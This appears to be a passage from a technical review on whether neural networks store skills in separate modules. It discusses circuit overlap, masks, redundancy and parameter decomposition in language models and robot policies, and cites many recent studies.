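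To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's behaviour. Overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the changes. That is plausible, but a rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding could explain some of the result.

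Mukherjee and colleagues also reported that the changes were nearly full-rank, meaning they used almost every available direction. This is also close to the chance level, since Altaf found, by a similar count, that random tables used 99.6% of their directions. In one released model, only 3% of the directions in the reinforcement-learning change were stronger than rounding error alone could produce.

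Rounding can affect robot policies even more. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) checked 12 public codebases for training vision-language-action (VLA) models. Nine had a default or documented recipe that keeps no fp32 copy of the trainable weights, so updates too small to change the rounded weights are permanently lost. In Singh's own runs without an fp32 copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at every check. Across 40 public versions of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, a median of 22% of the sampled action-network weights were identical to the starting model's.

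Comparing changed weights in such policies would partly measure rounding. The updates lost to rounding also matter for behaviour. Keeping a higher-precision copy of the weights raised π0.5's success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%.

### What do a humanoid robot's motions have in common?

Cosines and masks are little use for comparing policies that started from different random weights, because their hidden units are in different orders. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, used measures that don't depend on this order. They trained many small networks to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, each for one motion (walking, dancing or a spin kick).

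For each of the robot's 29 joints, Cheng and colleagues averaged the size of the weights leading from it into the first layer. The pattern was nearly the same for all three motions. The waist and hip-pitch joints had the largest weights, followed by the rest of the legs and then the arms. Networks trained to imitate the original ones had the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning. They suggest that the pattern reflects the robot's body.

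They also compared first layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers represent the same inputs as similar. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, but two random layers score about 0.5. Networks for the same motion scored between 0.92 and 0.94, and networks for different motions scored between 0.69 and 0.82, roughly 45% to 75% of the way from the chance score to the same-motion score.

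Each network performed only one motion, so this shows that the three skills need similar early processing. It does not show that one policy would store that processing once and use it for all three. The network that learned two separate sums did not reuse its weights this way.

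## Why does overlap not settle whether skills are modular?

Overlap shows which parts of a network two skills share, whereas modularity depends on what happens to one skill when someone removes or moves the other. Two skills can share many parts that hardly matter, or only a few that both need. In the robot audit, for instance, the cosine between task vectors did not predict which skills an edit would harm. The most detailed evidence on why this happens comes from language models, where researchers can trace a task through the network.

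### Shared parts and shared function

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. In a transformer, its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the connections that carry one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

To test a circuit, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet". On every edge outside the circuit, they replace the signal with the one from a contrasting prompt, "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is carrying the task. The score is

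faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on the normal prompt, and b′ is its performance on the contrasting one. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, so it captures shared function rather than shared parts. Across nine tasks, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the overlap between the circuits' nodes. Nearly identical circuits can be expected to do each other's tasks, and nearly separate ones to fail at them, but moderate overlap predicted little. The circuits for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit scored only 0.20 on the category task. The Jaccard index is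 the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains part of the asymmetry. Edges also differ greatly in importance. The edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, and an automated search that missed this edge found no working circuit for subject–verb agreement until it could include 1,000 edges.

A later study found the opposite combination, with little overlap but some shared function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were functional, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

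| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of edges | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Cross-task faithfulness distinguishes the three rows, while overlap hardly does. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The effect was modest, since a formal circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, but it was clearer when they built circuits from whole nodes or single neurons. In the journal version (2026), they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them.

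Hanna and colleagues agree in principle that a measure of overlap should give more weight to important edges. When they tried such measures, however, every pair of circuits scored about the same, probably because fast methods for estimating an edge's importance are better at ranking edges than at measuring how important each one is.

### How large should the parts be?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole attention heads and MLPs and then from single MLP neurons. They compared the damage from removing each task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

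When circuits were made of whole components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When they were made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The same models therefore look distributed at the scale of components and fairly modular at the scale of neurons. But the neuron circuits were not stable modules, since typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the set that recurred across the task, compared with 89% of components.

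How much two circuits overlap can depend more on the method used to find them than on the task. Component circuits that two standard methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks averaged 0.56. Components found in only one task's circuit were rarely specific to that task, since removing them usually harmed other tasks at least as much. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components unique to its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

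### Are single weights the right thing to count?

Superposition is one reason why large parts such as attention heads serve many tasks, and it also makes single weights hard to interpret. Suppose that a layer has two units but represents three features, each as a direction 120 degrees from the other two. The next layer detects a feature by measuring how much of the activity lies along its direction. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three detectors read

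1, cos 120° = −0.5, and cos 240° = −0.5

The task doesn't require the first feature to suppress the others. The two negative values are side effects of fitting three directions into two dimensions, and they do little harm if the features rarely occur together. When the first direction lies along the first unit, all three features use that unit. Counting shared units would therefore suggest that the features are mixed, even though each has its own detector.

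Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such side effects in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. They calculated the direct effects that tokens, positions and internal features have on one another and on the output. This gave 331 million "virtual weights", each a product of the model's actual weight tables.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model must predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, so Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight. It does little harm because other parts of the model counteract it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

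Across the model, helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. When the researchers removed the 70% of virtual weights that least affected the output, the model's loss rose by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. A mask that selects the largest connections could therefore include many that do nothing for the skill, and the overlap between two such masks could be mostly interference.

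Selecting weights by their effect instead of their size would improve overlap measures but not make them decisive. The virtual weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were still mixed at moderate levels of effect, and even the helpful ones outnumbered the model's actual weights. It is also impossible to delete a single virtual weight by editing the model, because each actual weight contributes to many virtual weights. For the same reason, the masks over actual weights in earlier sections are probably even harder to interpret.

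### Can a mask create a skill?

Training a mask to find a skill in a network may create the skill instead. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), masks applied to untrained networks with random weights reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where guessing would score 10% on both. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), part of an untrained image classifier, with its random weights unchanged, matched a trained network called ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

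This is possible because a mask can hold a lot of information. The number of bits needed to specify which fraction p of N weights to keep is about

N × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

When p is one half, this equals one bit per weight. *Slot Machines* (2021) shows that one bit per weight can be enough for a small digit classifier to reach 97.0% accuracy. Its method chose between two fixed random values for each connection. Across about 266,000 connections, those choices amount to 33 kilobytes of information learned from the training data.

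The same issue affects the masks that recovered 99% of fine-tuned accuracy from a sum of task vectors. Each mask could hold up to one bit per weight, or about 38 megabytes for a network with 300 million weights, and the researchers calculated it from the task's own vector. The mask therefore contains information about which changes belong to the task, and some of the recovered accuracy may come from that information. A useful control would leave the task's vector out of the sum and apply its mask anyway. If accuracy stayed high, the mask would be supplying much of the skill.

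Very sparse masks hold less information, but not always a negligible amount. By the same formula, recording which 8,500 of 85 million weights were chosen, as in the RoBERTa grafts, takes about 16 kilobytes.

Removal tests address this problem well. If a mask builds a new skill from weights the whole network wasn't using, deleting those weights should do no more harm than deleting others. The masks in the earlier experiment with two separate sums passed such a test, which would be very unlikely if they had created the skills.

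### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that performs a task perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways.

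Many of these circuits must overlap, so the network does not contain 85 separate copies of XOR. But if two skills each had 85 valid circuits, there would be 7,225 ways to pair them, each with its own overlap. A study that finds one circuit per skill reports the overlap for only one of those pairs.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. It fell as the researchers trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. A policy with many skills may therefore have fewer alternative explanations for each skill. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

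Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits in GPT-2. In their main task, one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each scored 100% when every other edge was set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

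Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Their results also give a reason to doubt that the circuits are independent copies of the skill, even though each is sufficient on its own. Deleting the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the rate expected from guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is inactive.

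In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether different circuits for one task do different things. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words in some tests and rare words in others. Searches with different word frequencies found different circuits, but so did repeated searches with the same frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.37 between circuits for different frequencies and 0.39 between circuits for the same frequency.

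The circuits for different word frequencies looked specialised, but their functions were almost the same. If the edges found only for rare words were specialised, they should help mainly with rare words. But when the researchers added each frequency's unique edges to the core that all the circuits shared, the gain on other frequencies was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the frequency where they had found the edges.

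The method could detect real specialisation. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, deletions had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed in both structure and function. Circuits can therefore be informative, but a difference in structure needs a test of function before it counts as a difference in mechanism.

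### What happens when a network compensates for damage?

Removal tests can also mislead, because another part of the network may take over from the part removed. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier examples. In GPT-2, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads that do little in normal use but restore performance when the main ones are removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It happens without retraining, because removing one component changes the input to later ones, and some of them then contribute more.

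Chen and colleagues found a striking case when they reduced the name task to a circuit of just three edges, which scored 86.7% on its own. They then deleted those edges from the full model:

| Edges deleted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9 |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6 |
| All three | 31.2 |

Anyone who deleted one edge at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. The edges form a chain, so if that were their only role, deleting one should be as bad as deleting two. They probably also belong to other routes that can replace one another. Accuracy after two deletions is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name instead of losing all information about the names.

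*Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports a similar pattern in activity instead of weights. When a language model learned a task from examples in its prompt, no single position in the examples was necessary. Replacing the activity at all the example answers at once made the model switch tasks up to 96% of the time.

Parts can also be removed in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) limited the search to 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. Each question took two steps to answer, such as one that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. Copying in the neurons' activity from a question about only the first step often made the model prefer that step's answer, "Simba" in this example. Copying the activity of all 12 neurons had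 this effect on 28 questions across three models. On 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect on their own.

Removing a part can also make it seem to do more than it does. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them therefore removed a constant signal that the model relied on rather than knowledge of a particular capital, which the comparison with random neurons could not have shown.

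### What can damage prove?

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem earlier, when studying patients with brain damage. If a patient can no longer do one task but can still do another, the lost task may just be harder. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation. This combination is called a double dissociation, and researchers have often taken it as evidence of separate modules.

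Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation between reading abstract words and reading concrete words in a network with no separate module for either skill. The network read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning mainly affected abstract words. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, mainly affected concrete words.

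Concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so the clean-up connections could recover them from poor input. The network also came to rely on those connections more for concrete words. The two sets of connections had different functions, but neither function was specific to one kind of word. Plaut also found that equally large lesions in the same place could have quite different effects, so two single cases may differ by chance. Results for the drawer specialists in the robot audit similarly depended on the order of the training data.

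In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Some removals stopped only one game. Those transistors performed basic operations, such as parts of addition, that one game needed and the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip had a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

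An engineer who wanted to disable only Donkey Kong on that chip could still use the result. A double dissociation can show that an edit is selective among the tested skills without showing what the edited part is for. The more non-target skills researchers test, the less likely they are to mistake a general operation for a specific skill.

### Selective damage or a fragile skill?

Suppose that a robot policy opens a drawer and turns on a stove, each with 95% success. Edit X is meant to remove the drawer skill and edit Y the stove skill. The table shows two possible sets of results, as success rates in percent:

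| Edit | Selective edits: drawer | Selective edits: stove | Fragile drawer skill: drawer | Fragile drawer skill: stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| X | 5 | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Y | 90 | 5 | 40 | 95 |

Edit X gives the same results in both cases, so a study needs edit Y to tell them apart. If only the total amount of damage matters, the edit that is worse for the drawer can't be better for the stove. In the fragile case, X is worse than Y for both skills, so it may simply do more damage to a policy whose drawer skill breaks easily. In the selective case, X is much worse for the drawer and Y is much worse for the stove, which a difference in total damage can't explain.

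Real results are often less clear than this, so it helps to first match the edits in size and compare them with random edits of the same size. If random edits also ruin the drawer skill and leave the stove skill intact, the drawer skill is fragile, as is likely the case for the two-step drawer task in the robot audit. Edits of equal size can still cause different amounts of disruption, so it also helps to vary their strength.

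Researchers can gradually strengthen each edit and plot stove success against drawer success. If only the total damage matters, both edits should follow the same curve. For example, stove success should be about 95% when drawer success has fallen to 40%, whichever edit caused the fall. If the edits are selective, the curves separate, because X lowers drawer success first and Y lowers stove success first.

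One can test whether the part of edit X that supposedly holds the drawer skill matters by restoring only that part to its original weights, then comparing the result with restoring random parts of the edit of the same size. If the part matters for opening drawers, restoring it should help much more than restoring random parts. If the drawer skill is merely fragile, both should help by similar amounts, because both reduce the total damage. Restoring everything that edit X changed would prove nothing, because it would bring back the original policy by definition.

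Researchers can then graft the same part into a related policy that has neither skill. If that policy can then open the drawer but not turn on the stove, the part is sufficient for the first skill but not the second, given what that policy could already do.

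## Could the modules be directions in weight space instead of groups of weights?

The example with rotated hidden units showed that a skill can be easy to remove even if no subset of the weights belongs to it. Parameter decomposition methods search for directions in weight space that can be removed in this way. They write a network's weights as a sum of components, and the network needs only a few of these for any one input. Task vectors are also directions in weight space, but they record what fine-tuning changed, while these components come from the finished network.

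The evidence so far comes from toy networks and language models. Many small operations seem to have their own directions, while a whole skill seems to combine some of its own directions with many that it shares.

### Two skills in the same four weights

Suppose that a layer has two inputs, two outputs and a table of four weights. With a semicolon between the rows, the table splits into two parts:

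(3, 1; −1, 3) = (2, 2; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −2, 2)

Each part is a rank-one matrix, a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ. Its output is u scaled by how far the input points along v. Part A reads along (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). Part B reads along (1, −1) and writes (1, −2). Suppose also that skill A's inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) and skill B's are always multiples of (1, −1).

| Edit | Output for skill A's input (1, 1) | Output for skill B's input (1, −1) |
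|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (2, −4) |
| Subtract part A | (0, 0) | (2, −4) |
| Subtract part B | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Set the top-left weight to zero | (1, 2) | (−1, −4) |

Both parts use all four weights, so their masks overlap completely. Deleting weights cannot remove one skill without changing the other's output, but subtracting that skill's part can.

The same table also splits into its two columns, (3, 0; −1, 0) and (0, 1; 0, 3), but then both skills need both parts. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine which split to use, because it depends only on the weights and both splits satisfy its rules. Parameter decomposition also uses the inputs, and it favors the first split because each input then needs one part instead of two.

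### From whole-network components to single directions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each of its components has a value for every weight in the network, so a component can span several layers. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- Faithful: they add up to the original weights, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.
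- Minimal: the network needs few of them for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps those with the largest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output without the rest.
- Simple: each component uses as few directions and layers as possible.

One test used a small network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units, so the functions have to share units. APD found a component for each function. The researchers then switched off half of the components at a time. The output barely changed if the component for the current input stayed on, but the error rose sharply if that component was switched off. Some components also partly computed a second function.

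APD was impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network. It also requires the user to estimate in advance roughly how many components an input uses, and a wrong estimate gives wrong components.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method, SPD, splits each weight table into rank-one "subcomponents", like parts A and B above. These take far less memory, but researchers must group them afterwards to recover an operation that spans several tables. A table can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

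SPD also trains small extra networks to predict how much each input needs each subcomponent, as a number g between 0 and 1. It then multiplies every subcomponent by a partly random strength m:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalises high values of g. The random strengths matter because two subcomponents can cancel each other out, in which case removing both would change nothing even though removing either one alone would.

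SPD recovered the known parts of the toy networks more accurately than APD, but the two methods disagreed about one weight table in the network with 100 functions. APD split the table that carries the hidden units' output into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found a single block that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to its setting for the number of active components. When they made SPD's penalty on g too strong, SPD also split the block into roughly one piece per function, and it reproduced the network's output less well. The same weights can therefore look modular or distributed depending on one setting, so researchers have to judge the result partly by how well the parts reproduce the network.

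### Ten thousand parts of a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended SPD to small transformers. The first decomposition of a full language model came in May 2026 from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights, but left out the embedding table, which holds more than half of those weights.

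Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes three main changes. It still tries random strengths, but it also searches for the combination that damages the output most and trains the subcomponents to withstand it. It adds a penalty for subcomponents that many inputs need, which makes the method less likely to merge unrelated operations. It also keeps a remainder for each table, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up exactly to the original weights.

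VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these (2.1%) at each token. In a separate test, the researchers varied the limit from half to four times the original, and the number in use hardly changed. This is good evidence that the number doesn't depend only on the limit.

The researchers ran the model without the remainders to see how much the subcomponents capture. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to predict text as well as the model without the remainders.

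| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82 |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12 |

The needed subcomponents account for most of the model's performance, but a model that runs on them alone is clearly worse. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are also essential. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when the researchers set all the weight tables to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because a thorough enough search can exploit tiny side effects of subcomponents that normally do almost nothing.

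The subcomponents often span several parts of the network's architecture, such as attention heads. In the attention layer the researchers studied most closely, every subcomponent that controls where the model attends was spread across more than one head. Someone searching for important heads could therefore conclude that several operations are mixed together, even if each has its own direction.

### Rewriting one direction

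Because a subcomponent reads along v and writes u, an editor can change what it does without changing what triggers it:

W(new) = W + (u(new) − u)vᵀ

This can alter every weight in a table, but it affects an input only to the extent that the input lies along v. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as a colon. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

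The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA offered a better trade-off between success and side effects. With only 10, LoRA did better on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers describe the emoticon example as "cherry picked", since the model had a few subcomponents that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

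Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made more selective edits to a 12-layer model. Their method decomposes only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. They chose two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Of the 248 subcomponents they found, some mattered for only one line and others for both.

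Removing the subcomponents specific to either completion suppressed it and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Swapping the write directions in two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is a stricter test than removal, because the method had not trained the subcomponents to work after such a swap. However, both completions are memorised phrases, which are much easier to isolate than a skill.

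The choice of training text affects whether the parts are selective. In a control experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model using only the two lines of code. The resulting parts were sufficient to reproduce both completions correctly, but removing them badly disrupted the model's output on unrelated text.

### Is a component a skill?

Most subcomponents are much smaller than a skill. Braun and colleagues describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm". For example, Goodfire's model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 90%. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and others predict a pronoun after the verb. But the most damaging combination of the other subcomponents cuts the probability to less than 0.05%.

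When the researchers required the set to withstand such combinations, they needed 150 subcomponents to predict this one word. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the set for predicting "his" after "The prince lost". The six were enough to produce the word, but they left out parts that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most studies that find subnetworks by training masks, including the work of Csordás and colleagues. The deletion tests in that work are separate evidence, however.

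Vigouroux and Sharkey came closest to testing a whole skill. They searched Goodfire's four-layer model for everything it needs to predict CSS, the code that styles web pages. The search took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. With only these switched on, the model predicted CSS roughly as before, with a divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On every other language the divergence was at least 2, and in English the model tended to repeat the word "the".

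The 1,638 subcomponents carry the skill, but many are also active on other text, so the researchers did not try removing all of them. Instead, they looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on other text. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made predictions worse for CSS and left them unchanged for other languages. This shows that some parts of the skill are modular, but not that the whole skill can be removed selectively.

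### How much depends on the method?

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that different inputs use separately, so it can't provide neutral evidence of modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network has such parts. The results are still informative, because a network without such parts would either need many components for every input or perform badly with only a few. SPD found a single block in the toy network, which shows that the method can return a shared part when one fits best.

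The individual subcomponents vary more between runs than their number does. When Goodfire's researchers repeated the full decomposition from a different random start, matched subcomponents had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5 in both their read and write directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because if an operation always uses several directions together, many different sets of subcomponents can add up to it, and only their sum is meaningful.

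The choice of inputs also affects how finely a method divides the network. On the two lines of Python code, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in Goodfire's model, while the full decomposition used 1,708. Parts that always work together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, even if they work separately on other inputs.

Redundancy is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delete a skill. If a network has two routes to the same output, the pressure to use few parts may leave one of them in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey found signs of this in their CSS decomposition. An engineer who removed every listed part could therefore leave the second route intact, and the network would still have the skill.

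*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the broader question of whether learned components reflect the model's computation or the pressure of the decomposition objective. It avoids this question by studying models trained to have mostly zero weights, where single weights can be meaningful without any decomposition. In ordinary dense models, it finds that components correspond to recognisable functions better than single weights do.

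*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Its method ties each component to a feature of the model's internal activity and trains it to reproduce the output of its own weight table instead of the model's final output. The method was tested on single weight tables in three models, the largest with eight billion weights.

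Cao and colleagues also measured whether a language model could identify which of five text examples did not activate a component. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for their components but only 20% of the time for VPD's, the rate expected from guessing. VPD's components had done much better in Goodfire's small model, so the method may not scale well without changes. However, Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on one table per model. Also, an editor may not be able to remove a component safely even if it is meaningful.

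### What about robot policies?

No one seems to have published a decomposition of a robot policy, or of any other policy trained by reinforcement learning. One obstacle is size, since the VLA model in the robot audit has about 50 times as many weights as Goodfire decomposed. Researchers could start with single tables, as Cao and colleagues did.

In language models, the components are trained to reproduce the probabilities of the next token. The closest equivalent for a robot is to train them to reproduce its next movement. But the error on a single movement is a poor guide to whether the robot can still perform a skill, so researchers would also have to run full episodes with chosen components switched on or off.

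The LIBERO-Object tasks would be good for trying this, because shared movements may explain why subtraction worked so badly there. If so, a decomposition should find many components that all the tasks need and a few that respond to particular items. Removing the components for one item should then stop the robot from handling that item while leaving the shared movements intact.

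## What makes training store skills together or apart?

Training tends to share weights between skills that need the same computation and to separate skills whose gradients conflict. When neither pressure is strong, the arrangement seems to depend partly on chance. Engineers can force a network to keep a skill in weights that they can later delete. This works fairly well, but a network built to be modular is weak evidence of how networks trained without that aim store skills.

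### When do two skills help or hinder each other?

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the errors on skills A and B, and let η be the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on skill B changes the error on skill A by about

−η g_Aᵀg_B

Training a network on skill B also improves skill A if the gradients for the two skills point in similar directions. If they point in opposite directions, training on B makes A worse, which researchers call interference. When the skills use separate weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero, and training on one neither helps nor harms the other.

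Suppose a network has a single weight w, which should be 1 for skill A and −1 for skill B. With errors of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the gradients at w = 0 are −2 and 2. They cancel, so training gets stuck halfway between the values the two skills need, and the network needs a second weight to learn both. If both skills need w = 1, they can share one weight, and training on either skill also improves the other.

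*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how interference can separate knowledge without anyone labelling it. In the paper's models, shared neurons are active on every document, and sink neurons are active only on documents from certain sources. When a fact appears in only one source, updates from every other source interfere with learning it in the shared neurons. The sinks receive far less interference, so they fit the fact first. This reduces the error, and therefore the gradient that would have stored the fact in the shared neurons. Ordinary networks have no sinks, but something similar might happen if some units are active mainly on one task.

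### Skills that build on other skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to study how skills depend on each other. The input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few are control bits, each with its own group of task bits. If one control bit is on, the network must decide whether that bit's group contains an odd number of 1s. If several are on, it must do the same for their groups combined.

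For example, suppose one group is 1, 0, 1 and the other is 1, 1, 1. The first has an even number of 1s and the second has an odd number, so the total number of 1s is odd. A network that can already classify each group as even or odd only has to combine the two results, which is much easier than learning a rule for all six bits.

In the main experiment, the combined skill covered four groups of four bits. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined skill when the training data also included the four simple skills, compared with none of 40 when the data included only the combined skill. Networks with two hidden layers learned it more often than networks with one (27 compared with 19 out of 40) and much faster. This is probably because the first layer works out the simple answers and the second combines them. If so, the combined skill depends on weights that the simple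 skills also use. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and are unsure whether real tasks have such strong effects.

They then tested whether networks store unrelated skills separately. They trained networks on two families of skills, each with three simple skills and their combination. The families had no task bits in common, so the computations for one had no obvious use in the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first combined skill, as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little retraining. Often they could partly recover the second combined skill too. Entanglement varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks the same pruning did remove the second skill.

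This separation is weaker than Csordás and colleagues found in the recurrent network that learned two sums. That network had a separate output for each sum, whereas every parity skill uses the same output. Ordinary training also gives a network no direct reason to keep each skill in a few neurons. Michaud and colleagues added one by training further on the first combined skill with the penalty

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

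where g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers couldn't recover the second combined skill at any level of pruning. This is a useful way to narrow a network, but it doesn't reveal how the network stored the skills before the extra training.

In the language model Llama-3.2-1B, deleting random neurons worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python code, once the researchers had retrained the model on Python. If the model has a distinct set of Python neurons, their method didn't find it. They didn't test what else the pruned models could do.

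### How much should an agent's skills share?

In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting. A language model proposes skills, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one. The researchers varied how many of the three network layers the skills shared, from none, which gives each skill its own network, to all of them.

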